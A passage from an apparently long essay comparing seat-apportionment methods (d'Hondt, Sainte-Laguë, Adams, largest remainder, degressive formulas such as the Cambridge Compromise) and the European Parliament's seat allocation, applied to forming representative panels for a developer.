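The Adams method rounds every quotient up. A divisor of 5 gives 11, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which is two seats too many, so the divisor has to rise. At 5.95 the quotients are 8.91, 4.20, 2.02, 1.18 and 0.50, and the panel becomes 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Group A loses both surplus seats, for the same reason that it gained both under d'Hondt.

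Americans know the d'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë methods as Jefferson's and Webster's methods. Thomas Jefferson proposed rounding down in 1792, and Congress used his method until 1832. The Belgian lawyer Victor D'Hondt proposed the same method for parliamentary elections in 1882. The French mathematician André Sainte-Laguë described Daniel Webster's method again in 1910. The United States has never used Adams's method, but Japan has adopted it for its House of Representatives.

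### Dividing by 1, 2, 3 or by 1, 3, 5

European election laws usually describe the same methods using a table of quotients, so officials don't have to search for a divisor. For d'Hondt, they divide each group's population by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the 20 seats to the 20 largest quotients. For Sainte-Laguë, they divide by 1, 3, 5 and so on. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (2026), a paper on election manipulation, defines both methods this way. The table below gives only each group's lowest winning quotient and highest losing one, because the full tables for the example are long.

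| Group | D'Hondt, lowest winner | D'Hondt, highest loser | Sainte-Laguë, lowest winner | Sainte-Laguë, highest loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 ÷ 12 = 4.42 | 53 ÷ 13 = 4.08 | 53 ÷ 21 = 2.52 | 53 ÷ 23 = 2.30 |
| B | 25 ÷ 5 = 5.00 | 25 ÷ 6 = 4.17 | 25 ÷ 9 = 2.78 | 25 ÷ 11 = 2.27 |
| C | 12 ÷ 2 = 6.00 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4.00 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4.00 | 12 ÷ 5 = 2.40 |
| D | 7 ÷ 1 = 7.00 | 7 ÷ 2 = 3.50 | 7 ÷ 1 = 7.00 | 7 ÷ 3 = 2.33 |
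| E | none | 3 ÷ 1 = 3.00 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3.00 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1.00 |

A group's d'Hondt quotient is the percentage of the population that each of its seats would represent if it got one more. With twelve seats, each of A's seats would represent 4.42 percent of the population, while E's only seat would represent 3 percent. By this measure, A has a better claim to a twelfth seat than E has to a first.

Sainte-Laguë divides by odd numbers, so a group's second quotient is a third of its first, compared with half under d'Hondt. Large groups therefore wait longer between seats.

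Janson (2011) shows in *Asymptotic Bias of Some Election Methods* that the table and the common divisor always lead to the same panel. In the d'Hondt columns, the lowest winning quotient is 4.42 and the highest losing one is 4.17, so any number between them, such as 4.3, works as the common divisor. The Sainte-Laguë quotients have to be doubled first, because dividing by 1, 3 and 5 gives half as much as dividing by ½, 1½ and 2½. The range is then 4.80 to 5.05, which includes the 5 that worked above.

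Adams's method divides by 0, 1, 2 and so on. Dividing by zero counts as an infinite quotient, so every group gets one seat before any group gets two. The remaining divisors are the same as d'Hondt's, so the method gives each group one seat and allocates the other 15 by d'Hondt. It cannot work with more groups than seats, which rules it out for a 100-member world assembly that treats every country as a group.

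Two groups can also have equal quotients when only one seat remains. Many countries, including Germany, break such ties by drawing lots, as *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* (2026) notes.

### Largest remainder

The largest-remainder method keeps the divisor fixed. It rounds each group's exact seat share down, then gives the leftover seats one at a time to the groups with the largest fractional parts. In the example, two seats remain after rounding down. The fractional parts are 0.6 for A and E, 0.4 for C and D, and 0 for B, so A and E get one extra seat each.

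| Group | Exact seat share | D'Hondt | Sainte-Laguë | Largest remainder | Adams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.6 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 5.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Largest remainder is the easiest method to explain to participants, but it has the serious defect that a group can lose a seat because the total number of seats has grown. Alexander Hamilton proposed the method for the US House of Representatives, and Congress described its apportionments from 1850 to 1900 as Hamilton's method. In 1880 the Census Bureau calculated the result for every House size from 275 to 350. *A New Perspective on Impartial and Unbiased Apportionment* (2022) recounts that Congress learned of the defect, which became known as the Alabama paradox, from these figures. The paradox helped lead Congress to abandon the method in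 1901, according to *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (2024).

Under the largest-remainder method, a group can lose a seat when the panel grows, even with only three groups. Suppose the groups have 43, 43 and 14 percent of the population. On a panel of ten, their exact shares are 4.3, 4.3 and 1.4. Rounding down leaves one seat over, which goes to the smallest group because it has the largest fraction, so the panel is 4, 4 and 2. If the developer adds an eleventh seat, the shares become 4.73, 4.73 and 1.54. Two seats are now left over, and they go to the two large groups, which have the largest fractions, so the panel is 5, 5 and 1. This cannot happen under a divisor method, because filling an extra seat means lowering the divisor, which never reduces any group's quotient.

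Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder agree in the five-group example, but they can give different results. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (Harrenstein, Lackner and Lackner, 2019) gives an example with 20 seats and six parties. The largest party has 79 of every 98 votes, so its proportional share is 16.1 seats. It gets 16 seats under largest remainder, 17 under Sainte-Laguë, 18 under d'Hondt and 14 under Adams.

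It gets 15 under a fifth method, Huntington–Hill, which the US House uses today. Huntington–Hill is a divisor method that rounds a quotient up when it exceeds the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers, such as √2 ≈ 1.41 for a quotient between 1 and 2. Between 0 and 1 the geometric mean is 0, so every group gets at least one seat. In the running example, Huntington–Hill gives the same panel as Sainte-Laguë, but only because D's 1.4 is just below 1.41 and C's 2.4 is just below 2.45.

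### Staying within the rounded share

Most people would accept that a group due 10.6 seats might get 10 or 11. D'Hondt gives A 12, and Adams gives it 9.

D'Hondt is the only divisor method that never gives a group less than its exact share rounded down, and Adams is the only one that never gives a group more than its exact share rounded up, as *Apportionment with Weighted Seats* (Chingoma, Endriss and colleagues, 2024) notes. Largest remainder always stays within both limits. The Balinski–Young theorem shows that no method can do this and also respond sensibly to every change in population.

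D'Hondt often gives a dominant group more seats than its rounded-up share. Janson calculates that this will happen about half the time on large panels for a group three times the average size. Group A, which is 2.65 times the average size, exceeds its rounded-up share on eight of the 20 panel sizes from 11 to 30 seats.

Sainte-Laguë can break either limit, but rarely does. With five groups, only a group with at least a third of the population can fall outside its range, so in the example only A can. Janson also considers the Swedish parliament of 2010, which had two parties at about 30 percent each and six at 5 to 8 percent, and puts the chance of falling outside the range at about one in 1,100 for each large party.

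Sainte-Laguë is the only divisor method under which no transfer of a seat between two groups would bring both closer to their exact shares, a property that *Beyond Lower Quota* (2026) calls near quota. D'Hondt's panel lacks this property, because moving one seat from A to E would reduce A's distance from its exact share from 1.4 seats to 0.4 and E's from 0.6 to 0.4. I find this a more persuasive complaint against d'Hondt than the breach of the upper limit, since the two groups could make the transfer without affecting anyone else.

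Guaranteeing every group a seat can push a large group below its lower limit. *Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations* (Wunder and Cutrone, 2026) studies three groups, one of them tiny, on a panel with very many seats. The chance of a breach is about 39 percent under Adams and 19 percent under Huntington–Hill or under Sainte-Laguë with a guaranteed seat. It shrinks to zero under d'Hondt with a guaranteed seat.

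Panels are often negotiated without a formula, but a developer can still use a divisor method to see whom such a panel favours. Kawane and colleagues look for the smallest set of adjustments to the groups' populations that would make a given method produce the negotiated panel. Suppose A has given up a seat to D, so the panel is 10, 5, 2, 2 and 1. Under Sainte-Laguë, their procedure leaves B, C and E unchanged and adjusts A's population share to 51.0 percent and D's to 7.3 percent, so the concession to D is modest.

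### Average size bias

Janson derives a formula for size bias, the average amount by which a group's seats exceed its exact share. For *m* groups, and a group with share *p* of the population, it is

(β − ½)(mp − 1)

where β is the fraction above which the method rounds up. D'Hondt never rounds a fraction up, so its β is 1. For Sainte-Laguë β is ½, and for Adams, which always rounds up, it is 0.

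The formula follows from the average effect of rounding. Fractions are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so each group loses half a seat on average when its share is rounded down, whatever its size. More generally, the average loss is β − ½. With *m* groups, this leaves m(β − ½) seats unfilled. Lowering the divisor restores them in proportion to population, so a group with population share *p* recovers pm(β − ½). Subtracting the group's average loss gives the formula.

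In *Pot and Ladle*, Flis, Slomczynski and Stolicki (2018) compare d'Hondt to a shared meal where everyone contributes equally to the pot but serves themselves with a ladle sized in proportion to their vote share. In the example, the five groups each put in half a seat, for a total of 2.5. A takes out 53 percent of that, or 1.33 seats, for a net gain of 0.83. E takes out 0.08, for a net loss of 0.43.

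| Group | D'Hondt, average | D'Hondt, 20 seats | Adams, average | Adams, 20 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.83 | +1.4 | −0.83 | −1.6 |
| B | +0.13 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 |
| C | −0.20 | −0.4 | +0.20 | +0.6 |
| D | −0.33 | −0.4 | +0.33 | +0.6 |
| E | −0.43 | −0.6 | +0.43 | +0.4 |

For Sainte-Laguë, every average is zero. Pukelsheim (2017) finds in *Favoring Some at the Expense of Others* that it is the only unbiased method among those that round at a fixed fraction. Largest remainder is also unbiased by Janson's measure. D'Hondt and Adams separate winners from losers at the average group size, here 20 percent, which is why B gains slightly from d'Hondt.

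Janson holds the groups' shares fixed and picks the number of seats at random from a range that grows without limit. The general formula requires that the shares have no simple arithmetic relation to each other, which rules out whole percentages, but he proves that for d'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and Adams the formula holds for whole percentages too. With whole percentages, the pattern of gains and losses repeats every 100 seats, so averaging d'Hondt's results over every panel size from 1 to 100 gives A a gain of exactly 0.825.

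An average over 100 panel sizes can mislead at the sizes people actually use. Flis and colleagues warn that formulas of this kind converge too slowly to be of much use for 3 to 30 seats. Over panels of 11 to 30 seats, d'Hondt gives A an average gain of 0.89, close to the formula. E's average loss is 0.62, nearly 50% more than the formula predicts, because E gets no seat on any of those panels. The formula is fairly accurate for large groups but understates how much d'Hondt disadvantages groups due less than one seat.

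### Simulations and elections

Harrenstein and colleagues tested the methods by simulation. They gave five parties random numbers of votes between 1 and 1,000, divided 100 seats among them, and repeated this a million times. Each time they checked whether the smallest party needed fewer votes per seat than the largest. With an unbiased method, this would happen about half the time.

D'Hondt favoured the smaller party in 11.9 percent of cases, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder each in 48.5 percent, Huntington–Hill in 55.7 percent and Adams in 87.6 percent. Sainte-Laguë probably falls just below 50 percent because parties due less than half a seat usually get nothing. The test measures how often a method favours the smaller party but not by how much, so it complements Janson's formula without confirming its exact values.

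Data from real legislatures show the same pattern. Schuster and Pukelsheim (2003) compared theory with data from Bavaria, the Swiss canton of Solothurn and the US House, and found a noticeable advantage for larger parties under d'Hondt and practically none under Sainte-Laguë or largest remainder. Flis and colleagues extended the d'Hondt formula to countries that divide seats separately in many districts. In data from eight EU countries, the extended formula predicted the seat counts of over 94 percent of parties to within 1.5 percent of the national seat total.

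The choice between Sainte-Laguë and Huntington–Hill is less settled. They differ mainly in how they treat groups due about one seat, and which is less biased depends on how one measures bias for those groups. Michel Balinski and Peyton Young, who wrote the standard book on apportionment, found less bias in Webster's method, which is the same as Sainte-Laguë. After the 1990 census, Massachusetts, which would have gained a seat under Webster, sued the federal government, arguing that Huntington–Hill's bias towards small states made it unconstitutional, but the US House still uses Huntington–Hill.

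### The order in which groups receive seats

Under a divisor method, no group loses a seat when the panel grows, so seats can be awarded one at a time, each to the group that gains when the panel grows by one. Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson (2025), in *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods*, argue that size bias is largely a matter of when groups get their seats. In one of their examples, two parties with 32 and 14 votes share ten seats. D'Hondt and Adams both give them seven and three, but the smaller party gets the second, fifth and eighth seats under Adams and the third, sixth and ninth under d'Hondt.

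They also prove that Adams's method always gives each group one seat, from largest to smallest, and then awards seats in d'Hondt's order from the beginning. That first round is the only difference between the two methods, although they are the furthest apart on size bias.

In the running example, E's first seat is the fifth awarded under Adams, the seventeenth under Sainte-Laguë, and the thirty-first or thirty-second under d'Hondt, where E ties with C. A developer using Sainte-Laguë who cuts the panel from 17 seats to 16, perhaps to save money, leaves E with no seat. Developers would be wise to fix the panel's size before anyone calculates the seats. Announcing a minimum group size does not prevent such exclusions, since a group can meet the minimum and still be too small to win a seat.

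The order matters more directly when seats come with different jobs. In Northern Ireland, parties choose most government departments in d'Hondt's order. After the 2022 election, Sinn Féin had 27 assembly seats, the Democratic Unionist Party 25, the Alliance Party 17 and the Ulster Unionists 9. With the top two posts and the justice ministry already assigned, Sinn Féin chose first, third and sixth, the Democratic Unionists second and fourth, the Ulster Unionists fifth and Alliance seventh. The method is supposed to save negotiating time, but the Democratic Unionists delayed the formation of the executive until 2024.

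A developer might similarly let groups take turns choosing which chapter of a specification to draft. With five chapters, the order would be A, A, B, A, A under d'Hondt; A, B, A, C, A under Sainte-Laguë; and A, B, C, D, E under Adams. The groups would probably care more about this order than about who gets the twentieth seat on the panel.

If everyone agrees on how much each seat is worth, the developer can apportion the seats by value instead of number. Chingoma and colleagues adapt d'Hondt to do this. They assign seats from most to least valuable, giving each to the group with the highest ratio of size to the total value it would then hold. In their example, groups with 60, 30 and 10 percent of the votes divide four seats worth 10, 6, 4 and 2. They receive 14, 6 and 2, against exact shares of 13.2, 6.6 and 2.2. But fairness is harder to guarantee than with equal seats. When two groups of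 the same size divide a chair worth 99 and an ordinary seat worth 1, no assignment comes close to giving each group 50.

### When rounding matters

D'Hondt's average bias in seats stays the same whatever the size of the panel, so A's bias of 0.83 seats is 4.1 percent of a 20-seat panel but less than 0.1 percent of a sample the size of Anthropic's.

The choice of method matters much more when groups are small. Suppose A still has 53 percent, but the other 47 percent belong to 20 groups of equal size, each due 0.47 of a seat. D'Hondt gives A all 20 seats, because its twentieth quotient, 2.65, is higher than any other group's first, 2.35. Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder give A 11 seats, and the 20 small groups draw lots for the other nine. A developer who consults many small religious or linguistic communities should avoid d'Hondt or merge the communities into larger groups before dividing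 the seats.

Rounding errors also add up over several panels. Suppose the developer runs ten panels of 20, one for each topic, and applies the same method to each. D'Hondt gives E none of the 200 seats, although it is due six. Sainte-Laguë gives E ten, and gives C 20 when it is due 24. Even a method with no size bias repeats its errors if the populations stay the same. The developer can avoid this by dividing all 200 seats at once. The exact shares are then whole numbers (106, 50, 24, 14 and 6), so all four methods agree, and the developer only has to spread each group's members over the topics.

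Panels that meet years apart are harder to pool, so a lottery may suit them better. The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed one that gives each group its exact share of seats on average, and on any one panel gives it that share rounded up or down to a whole number. Gölz, Peters and Procaccia (2022), in *In This Apportionment Lottery, the House Always Wins*, construct a lottery that does this and also never takes a seat from a group when the panel grows. The drawback is that if there is only one panel, E has a 40 percent chance of getting no seat.

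The developer can also correct for rounding by weighting the panel's votes, as it would weight training comparisons. If the seats are divided 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1, the developer could match each group's total voting weight to its exact share by counting each vote from A as 0.96, from C as 1.2, from D as 1.4 and from E as 0.6. The panel would still deliberate as 20 people, however, and C's two members would have to make the case for 12 percent of the population against A's eleven.

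## Giving small groups more than their share: degressive proportionality

D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and similar methods base each group's share on its headcount, and any advantage they give small groups is a side effect of rounding. A developer who wants to give small groups more than their proportional share, perhaps because one large group could otherwise outvote everyone else, can write that advantage into the formula. The European Union's treaties require such an advantage, called degressive proportionality, in the European Parliament. Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2018), in *Degressive Representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019–2024*, find the name paradoxical and compare the idea to taxation, which can also be degressive, proportional or progressive.

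An allocation is degressively proportional if it meets two conditions:

1. No smaller group gets more seats than a larger one.
2. The number of people per seat rises with the size of the group.

The Parliament set out both conditions in a 2007 resolution. Very different panels can meet them. Four seats for each of the five groups would meet them, and so would the panel that Adams's method produces (9, 5, 3, 2 and 1), where each of A's members represents 5.9 percent of the population and E's only member represents 3 percent. The Sainte-Laguë panel (11, 5, 2, 1 and 1) fails the second condition, because each of A's members represents 4.8 percent and D's only member represents 7 percent.

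### When whole seats break the second condition

Suppose two groups with 51 and 49 percent of the population share three seats. If the larger group gets two, each of its representatives stands for 25.5 percent of the population, while the smaller group's only representative stands for 49 percent, which breaks the second condition. Giving the smaller group two seats breaks the first condition. No split of three seats satisfies both, although an equal split of two or four seats would.

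Seven mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge in January 2011 to discuss this problem at the Parliament's request. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, recounts that they had a method that always met the second condition, but it could leave the Parliament with fewer seats than it wanted. They preferred to amend the definition so that the second condition applies to each state's share "before rounding to whole numbers". With two groups and three seats, a formula might give unrounded shares of 1.52 and 1.48. These give 33.6 and 33.1 percent of the population per seat, which meets the condition, and the shares are then rounded to two seats and one.

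The European Council wrote the amendment into EU law in 2013 and kept it in the decision now in force (European Council, 2023).

Cegiełka (2011), in *Degressive Proportionality in the European Parliament*, objects that the change mainly helps people who design formulas. A degressive formula obviously gives degressive results before rounding, but politicians who negotiate whole seats directly have no unrounded shares to test. Some of the amendment's proposers later had the same problem. In *A 700-Seat No-Loss Composition for the 2019 European Parliament*, Grimmett, Pukelsheim and colleagues (2017) had to test whole seats because the legal definition made no sense for seats that states already held.

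### Base seats plus a proportional part

The Cambridge meeting recommended a formula known as the Cambridge Compromise. Every state gets the same number of base seats, and population determines the rest. A state with population *p* gets

min(b + p/d, M)

seats, rounded up to a whole number. Here *b* is the base, *M* is a cap, and *d* is the common divisor. The recommended base was five, and the treaty sets the cap at 96. With the populations of 2011 the divisor was 819,000, so each state got five seats plus one for every 819,000 residents or part of that number. Malta, with about 413,000 people, got six seats, and France, with 64.7 million, got 85.

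The base controls how much small groups gain. In the example with 20 seats, the panels would be:

| Base seats per group | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Adams) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

After each group gets one base seat, 15 seats remain. A divisor of 8 gives quotients of 6.6, 3.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4, which round up to 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1.

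The same base has a bigger effect when there are more groups. If each group gets one base seat, those seats take up a quarter of the panel with five groups and three quarters with fifteen. Grimmett describes one remedy the Cambridge meeting discussed, limiting the fraction of seats that the guaranteed minimum can take up. With a limit of 25 percent, the Parliament's minimum would stay at six seats for up to 31 states and fall to five for 32 to 37. A developer who expects to add groups later needs a rule like this from the start.

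The choice of rounding method matters less than it seems, because changing the base can have the same effect. Rounding up with a base of *b* gives the same result as rounding to nearest with a base of *b* + ½, or rounding down with a base of *b* + 1. The developer would therefore get the same panel from one base seat as from giving each group two seats and dividing the other ten by d'Hondt.

The Cambridge meeting chose a base of five seats with rounding up, rather than a base of six with rounding to the nearest whole number, because of Malta. Both methods gave Malta six seats, but with a base of six, it would have gained a seventh if it had 8,000 more residents.

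The cap does little for small groups. The tables in *A Power-Weighted Variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim, 2011) show that Germany would have had 104 seats in 2011 without the cap. The eight seats Germany lost went to the seven next-largest states, with France getting two, because a lower divisor benefits big states first.

A formula with base seats is easy to justify to the people it affects. Pukelsheim (2024), in *Composition of the European Parliament*, describes the Cambridge Compromise as a mix of "one state, one vote" and "one person, one vote". In today's 720-seat Parliament, the compromise would give each of the 27 states six seats and divide the other 558 in proportion to population, subject to the cap.

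### Powers and square roots

Another approach is to raise each group's population *p* to a power *t* between 0 and 1 and divide the seats in proportion to the results. Before rounding, a group twice as large as another gets 2ᵗ times as many seats, which is twice as many when *t* is 1, 1.87 times as many when *t* is 0.9, and the same number when *t* is 0. The number of people per seat is proportional to p¹⁻ᵗ, so any *t* below 1 satisfies the second condition before rounding.

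Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim gave each EU state five base seats, then divided the rest in proportion to population raised to a power, trying a range of exponents. At 0.01, every state got 27 or 28 seats. At 27.5, Germany got 595 and every other state got six. Exponents of 0.9 and 0.91 gave Germany exactly 96. This was the aim, because the formula then needs no separate cap. Medium-sized states also did better than under the Cambridge Compromise. At 0.9, for example, Greece got 21 seats instead of 19.

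The drawback is that the adjusted numbers have no clear meaning. At an exponent of 0.9, Italy's 60.3 million people become about 10.1 million "apportionment units", and Grimmett and colleagues ask how anyone would explain this to an Italian citizen. They also think the formula conflicts with equal voting power, and would defend it only as a step towards the Cambridge Compromise.

The square root mentioned earlier is the case where *t* is ½. In the example, the square roots of the five percentages are 7.28, 5, 3.46, 2.65 and 1.73. Scaled to add up to 20, they become 7.24, 4.97, 3.44, 2.63 and 1.72, which Sainte-Laguë rounds to 7, 5, 3, 3 and 2.

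The table compares these panels. The figures in brackets show the percentage of the population that each seat represents. The bottom row shows how much support the proposed rule on criticising religious leaders would have if each group's members split the way their region does.

| Group | Sainte-Laguë on population | Sainte-Laguë on population to the power 0.9 | One base seat, the rest rounded up | Sainte-Laguë on square roots |
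|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 (4.8) | 10 (5.3) | 8 (6.6) | 7 (7.6) |
| B | 5 (5.0) | 5 (5.0) | 5 (5.0) | 5 (5.0) |
| C | 2 (6.0) | 2 (6.0) | 3 (4.0) | 3 (4.0) |
| D | 1 (7.0) | 2 (3.5) | 2 (3.5) | 3 (2.3) |
| E | 1 (3.0) | 1 (3.0) | 2 (1.5) | 2 (1.5) |
| Support | 47.0% | 49.5% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

The last two panels meet both conditions after rounding. The panel with an exponent of 0.9 does not, because each of C's members represents more people than each of B's. Only the rounding causes this failure. The formula itself is degressive, so this panel would be legal under the EU's amended definition.

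The base-seat and square-root panels differ by one seat, which goes to A under the base seat and to D under the square root. In general, base seats help the smallest groups most and guarantee them a place, while weighting by a power of population also helps mid-sized groups. Under the square root, a group with 0.1% of the population could still get no seat, since its unrounded share of this panel would be about 0.3 of a seat.

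The mathematician Victoriano Ramírez González proposed a hybrid formula that gives each EU state three base seats, then divides 60 percent of the remaining seats in proportion to population and 40 percent in proportion to the square root of population. Ramirez (2024) argues that a formula should not only meet the two conditions but also make the number of people per seat change smoothly from one state to the next.

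An older proposal, from 1992, worked like tax bands. Each state would have had six seats, plus one for every 500,000 people between 1 and 25 million, one for every million between 25 and 60 million, and one for every two million above that. European governments never strictly applied it. Cegiełka proves that an allocation is always degressively proportional if each further seat requires more people than the one before. Bands are probably the easiest version to explain to someone uncomfortable with exponents, but the developer has to defend every threshold.

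### The European Parliament's attempts to adopt a formula

For decades, when a country joined the EU, the Parliament added seats for it to avoid taking them from other states. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, ended this practice by limiting the Parliament to 751 seats, with at least six and at most 96 for each state. The Parliament's constitutional affairs committee then commissioned the Cambridge meeting, partly to "eliminate the political bartering" over seats, and told the participants to ignore how many seats each state already had.

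Under the resulting formula, 16 of the 27 states would have lost seats. Portugal, the Czech Republic and Hungary would each have lost four of their 22, and most other states with 7 to 11 million people would have lost three. Germany would also have lost three, but only because of the treaty's cap. France would have gained eleven, and Britain and Spain eight each.

| State | Seats in 2011 | Cambridge Compromise, 2011 | After Brexit | Since 2024 |
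|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| France | 74 | 85 | 79 | 81 |
| Spain | 54 | 62 | 59 | 61 |
| Poland | 51 | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| Greece | 22 | 19 | 21 | 21 |
| Hungary | 22 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Sweden | 20 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Austria | 19 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Malta | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Grimmett, who presented the proposal to the committee, recalls that members from several medium-sized countries were "particularly implacable". At the second meeting, only the member in charge of the file and one other speaker supported the formula. Some members complained that the mathematicians should have designed a formula to reproduce the existing allocation of seats. The committee voted down amendments to adopt the Cambridge Compromise or either of two alternatives, and called instead for talks with governments about a "durable and transparent" formula. The original brief had also asked for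 the formula to be impartial to politics, but the committee left out that requirement.

Change was difficult because members were voting on their own jobs and their colleagues', and it needed the agreement of every government, including those whose countries would lose.

In 2013 the heads of government asked for a permanent system before the 2019 election. The committee held another workshop in January 2017 but accepted none of the four formulas experts offered there: the Cambridge Compromise, the Power Compromise (base seats plus a power of population), a variant that applies a power directly between the limits of 6 and 96 seats, and an equal mixture of population and its square root.

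By then Britain was leaving, which would free 73 seats, and the committee wanted a Parliament of 700 to 710 members in which no state lost seats. The two formulas based on powers could avoid losses only in a Parliament of more than 720. Under the equal mixture, Lithuania would have lost a seat even in a Parliament of 751.

The mathematicians tried to meet this request with a "no-loss" version of the Cambridge Compromise. The 27 remaining states already held 678 seats. This allocation violated the second condition in ten places (for example, a French member represented more people than a German one), and fixing the violations took another 16 seats. In a Parliament of 700, that left six seats for the formula to allocate. Grimmett and colleagues called this version objective and transparent "but not durable".

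The Parliament settled on 705 seats in 2018 without using a formula. Pukelsheim and Grimmett complain that nobody explained why it chose 705, or why certain states received the eleven seats beyond what the repairs required. They write that the allocation emerged from "haggling and bargaining behind closed doors". The allocation met both conditions with the populations of the time, but by 2023 a draft report of the European Parliament counted six new breaches, because populations had changed since the seats were allocated.

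The same thing happened in the next round. In 2023 the Parliament proposed 716 seats and left over-represented countries' seats unchanged, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament recommends a 716-seat chamber for 2024-2029 legislature*. Agence Europe's *Agreement in EU Council on European Parliament chamber set at 720 MEPs* reports that governments then added two seats for France and one each for Belgium and Poland. The Parliament consented by 515 votes to 74.

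Current party totals in Müller (2026), *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)*, confirm that this composition of 720 seats is still in force in December 2026. Under the 2023 decision, the Parliament is asked to propose a permanent method by the end of 2026 and, if possible, an allocation for the term starting in 2029 by the end of 2027. Progress has been slow. The committee heard three proposals in early 2024, and a year later Pukelsheim (2025), *Five recommendations*, was still urging it to finish its work. Parltrack's *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* lists the file as awaiting a committee decision. One amendment there praises the Power Compromise for, among other things, how it represents medium-sized countries, the group most responsible for the failure of the 2011 proposal.

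The Parliament cannot keep adding seats to avoid losses, because it is only 31 seats below the treaty's limit. According to CEP's *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (2026), admitting all the Western Balkan countries at once would push it over that limit.

### Choosing a formula after the groups know their sizes

When the Parliament's committee debated formulas in 2011, every member could look up how many seats each one would give their country. When the results are known in advance, choosing an exponent amounts to choosing who gains seats. In the five-group example, D would argue for the square root and A for population, and both could give principled reasons. B has five seats in every column of the comparison above, so its members might be the best people to ask which formula to use.

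The problem is worse when groups already hold seats. Suppose the developer has used Sainte-Laguë to fill a 20-seat panel, giving A 11 seats, and now wants to give each group one base seat and divide the rest proportionally. A would drop to eight seats. If A can refuse to lose any, the panel has to grow to 26, divided 11, 6, 4, 3 and 2.

A developer can avoid bargaining over seats more easily than the Parliament can, as long as it acts early. Its panel can disband after its work, so the next one can form without any sitting members, and the developer doesn't need every group's consent. It can publish the base or exponent, the rounding method, the panel's size and the source of the population figures before it decides which groups to include. It should also publish a rule for adding groups and a date for recounting populations, since bargaining would otherwise resume at those points.

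If the groups already know their sizes, as countries do, the developer cannot keep the numbers secret and must justify each parameter without referring to the result. One base seat can be justified on the grounds that every group needs someone to speak for it. An exponent of 0.9 is much harder to justify without referring to the result, such as the 96 seats it gives Germany. A gradual transition can also help, for instance by starting with an exponent that roughly reproduces the current panel and changing it on a fixed schedule.

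Bargaining has at least produced allocations that every EU government accepted, while no formula has got past the committee. A company can impose a formula more easily, but the groups that lose from it will have no chance to refuse it.

### Equal weights in simulated surveys

AI researchers have compared weights of this kind for a different purpose, predicting what a country's people think. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a country into groups by age, gender and, where relevant, education, religion or ethnicity. A language model writes several perspectives for each group, and a model then predicts how a person with each perspective would answer a survey question. The method averages these predictions into one distribution of answers per group, then combines the distributions into an estimate for the country.

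Wu and colleagues tried three sets of weights for that last step. The first was proportional to each group's estimated share of the population, the second weighted all groups equally, and the third gave smaller groups more weight than larger ones. They tested each set with four language models on 2,088 questions across 131 countries, and measured the distance between the predicted and actual answers (0 is a perfect match).

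| Model | Population weights | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights did best with all four models, but they reduced the error by only 0.5 to 2.9 percent compared with population weights. The choice of method mattered far more, since the best version had 13 to 25 percent less error on the same questions than Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on different communities. On a subset of questions about health and the environment, equal weights did best with three models, and the three sets of weights performed almost equally with the fourth, Mistral.

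The inverse weights are proportional to one minus a group's share. With about 32 groups per question, the average implied by the paper's totals, they are nearly equal. They differ more with only five groups. On the 20-seat panel, inverse weights would give A 2.35 seats and E 4.85, which breaks the first condition of degressive proportionality.

These results are weak evidence for giving small groups extra influence. Wu and colleagues found that the model's predictions tended to be worse for groups with more weight, so equal weights helped by reducing the influence of the worst predictions. They do not know why larger groups had larger errors, and they warn that equal weighting is "not a universal fairness rule".

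The population weights were also approximate, because Wu and colleagues multiplied the separate shares. If half of a country's people are women and a fifth are over 65, women over 65 count as a tenth of the population, although their true share is usually larger because women usually live longer. With correct shares and accurate predictions for every group, population weights would reproduce the country's opinion exactly, and equal weights would generally distort it.

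## Checking how much a seat counts when the panel decides

How much a group's seats matter depends on how the panel votes. In the five-group example, suppose each group's members vote as a bloc and a change to the specification needs 11 of the 20 votes. Group A can then decide everything alone under both d'Hondt (12 seats) and Sainte-Laguë (11).

Researchers who study voting power call a group in A's position a dictator and a group whose vote never matters a dummy. *Voting in the European Union* illustrates both terms with political parties. A group can be a dummy even when there is no dictator. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four jurisdictions with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three have a majority, so those three are equally powerful and the fourth can never change the result.

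The developer can limit A's power by raising the threshold. If a change needs 14 votes, A's 11 Sainte-Laguë seats are not enough to pass it. A still has a veto, because the other groups have only nine seats between them. To pass a change, A needs the support of B, or of C and either D or E.

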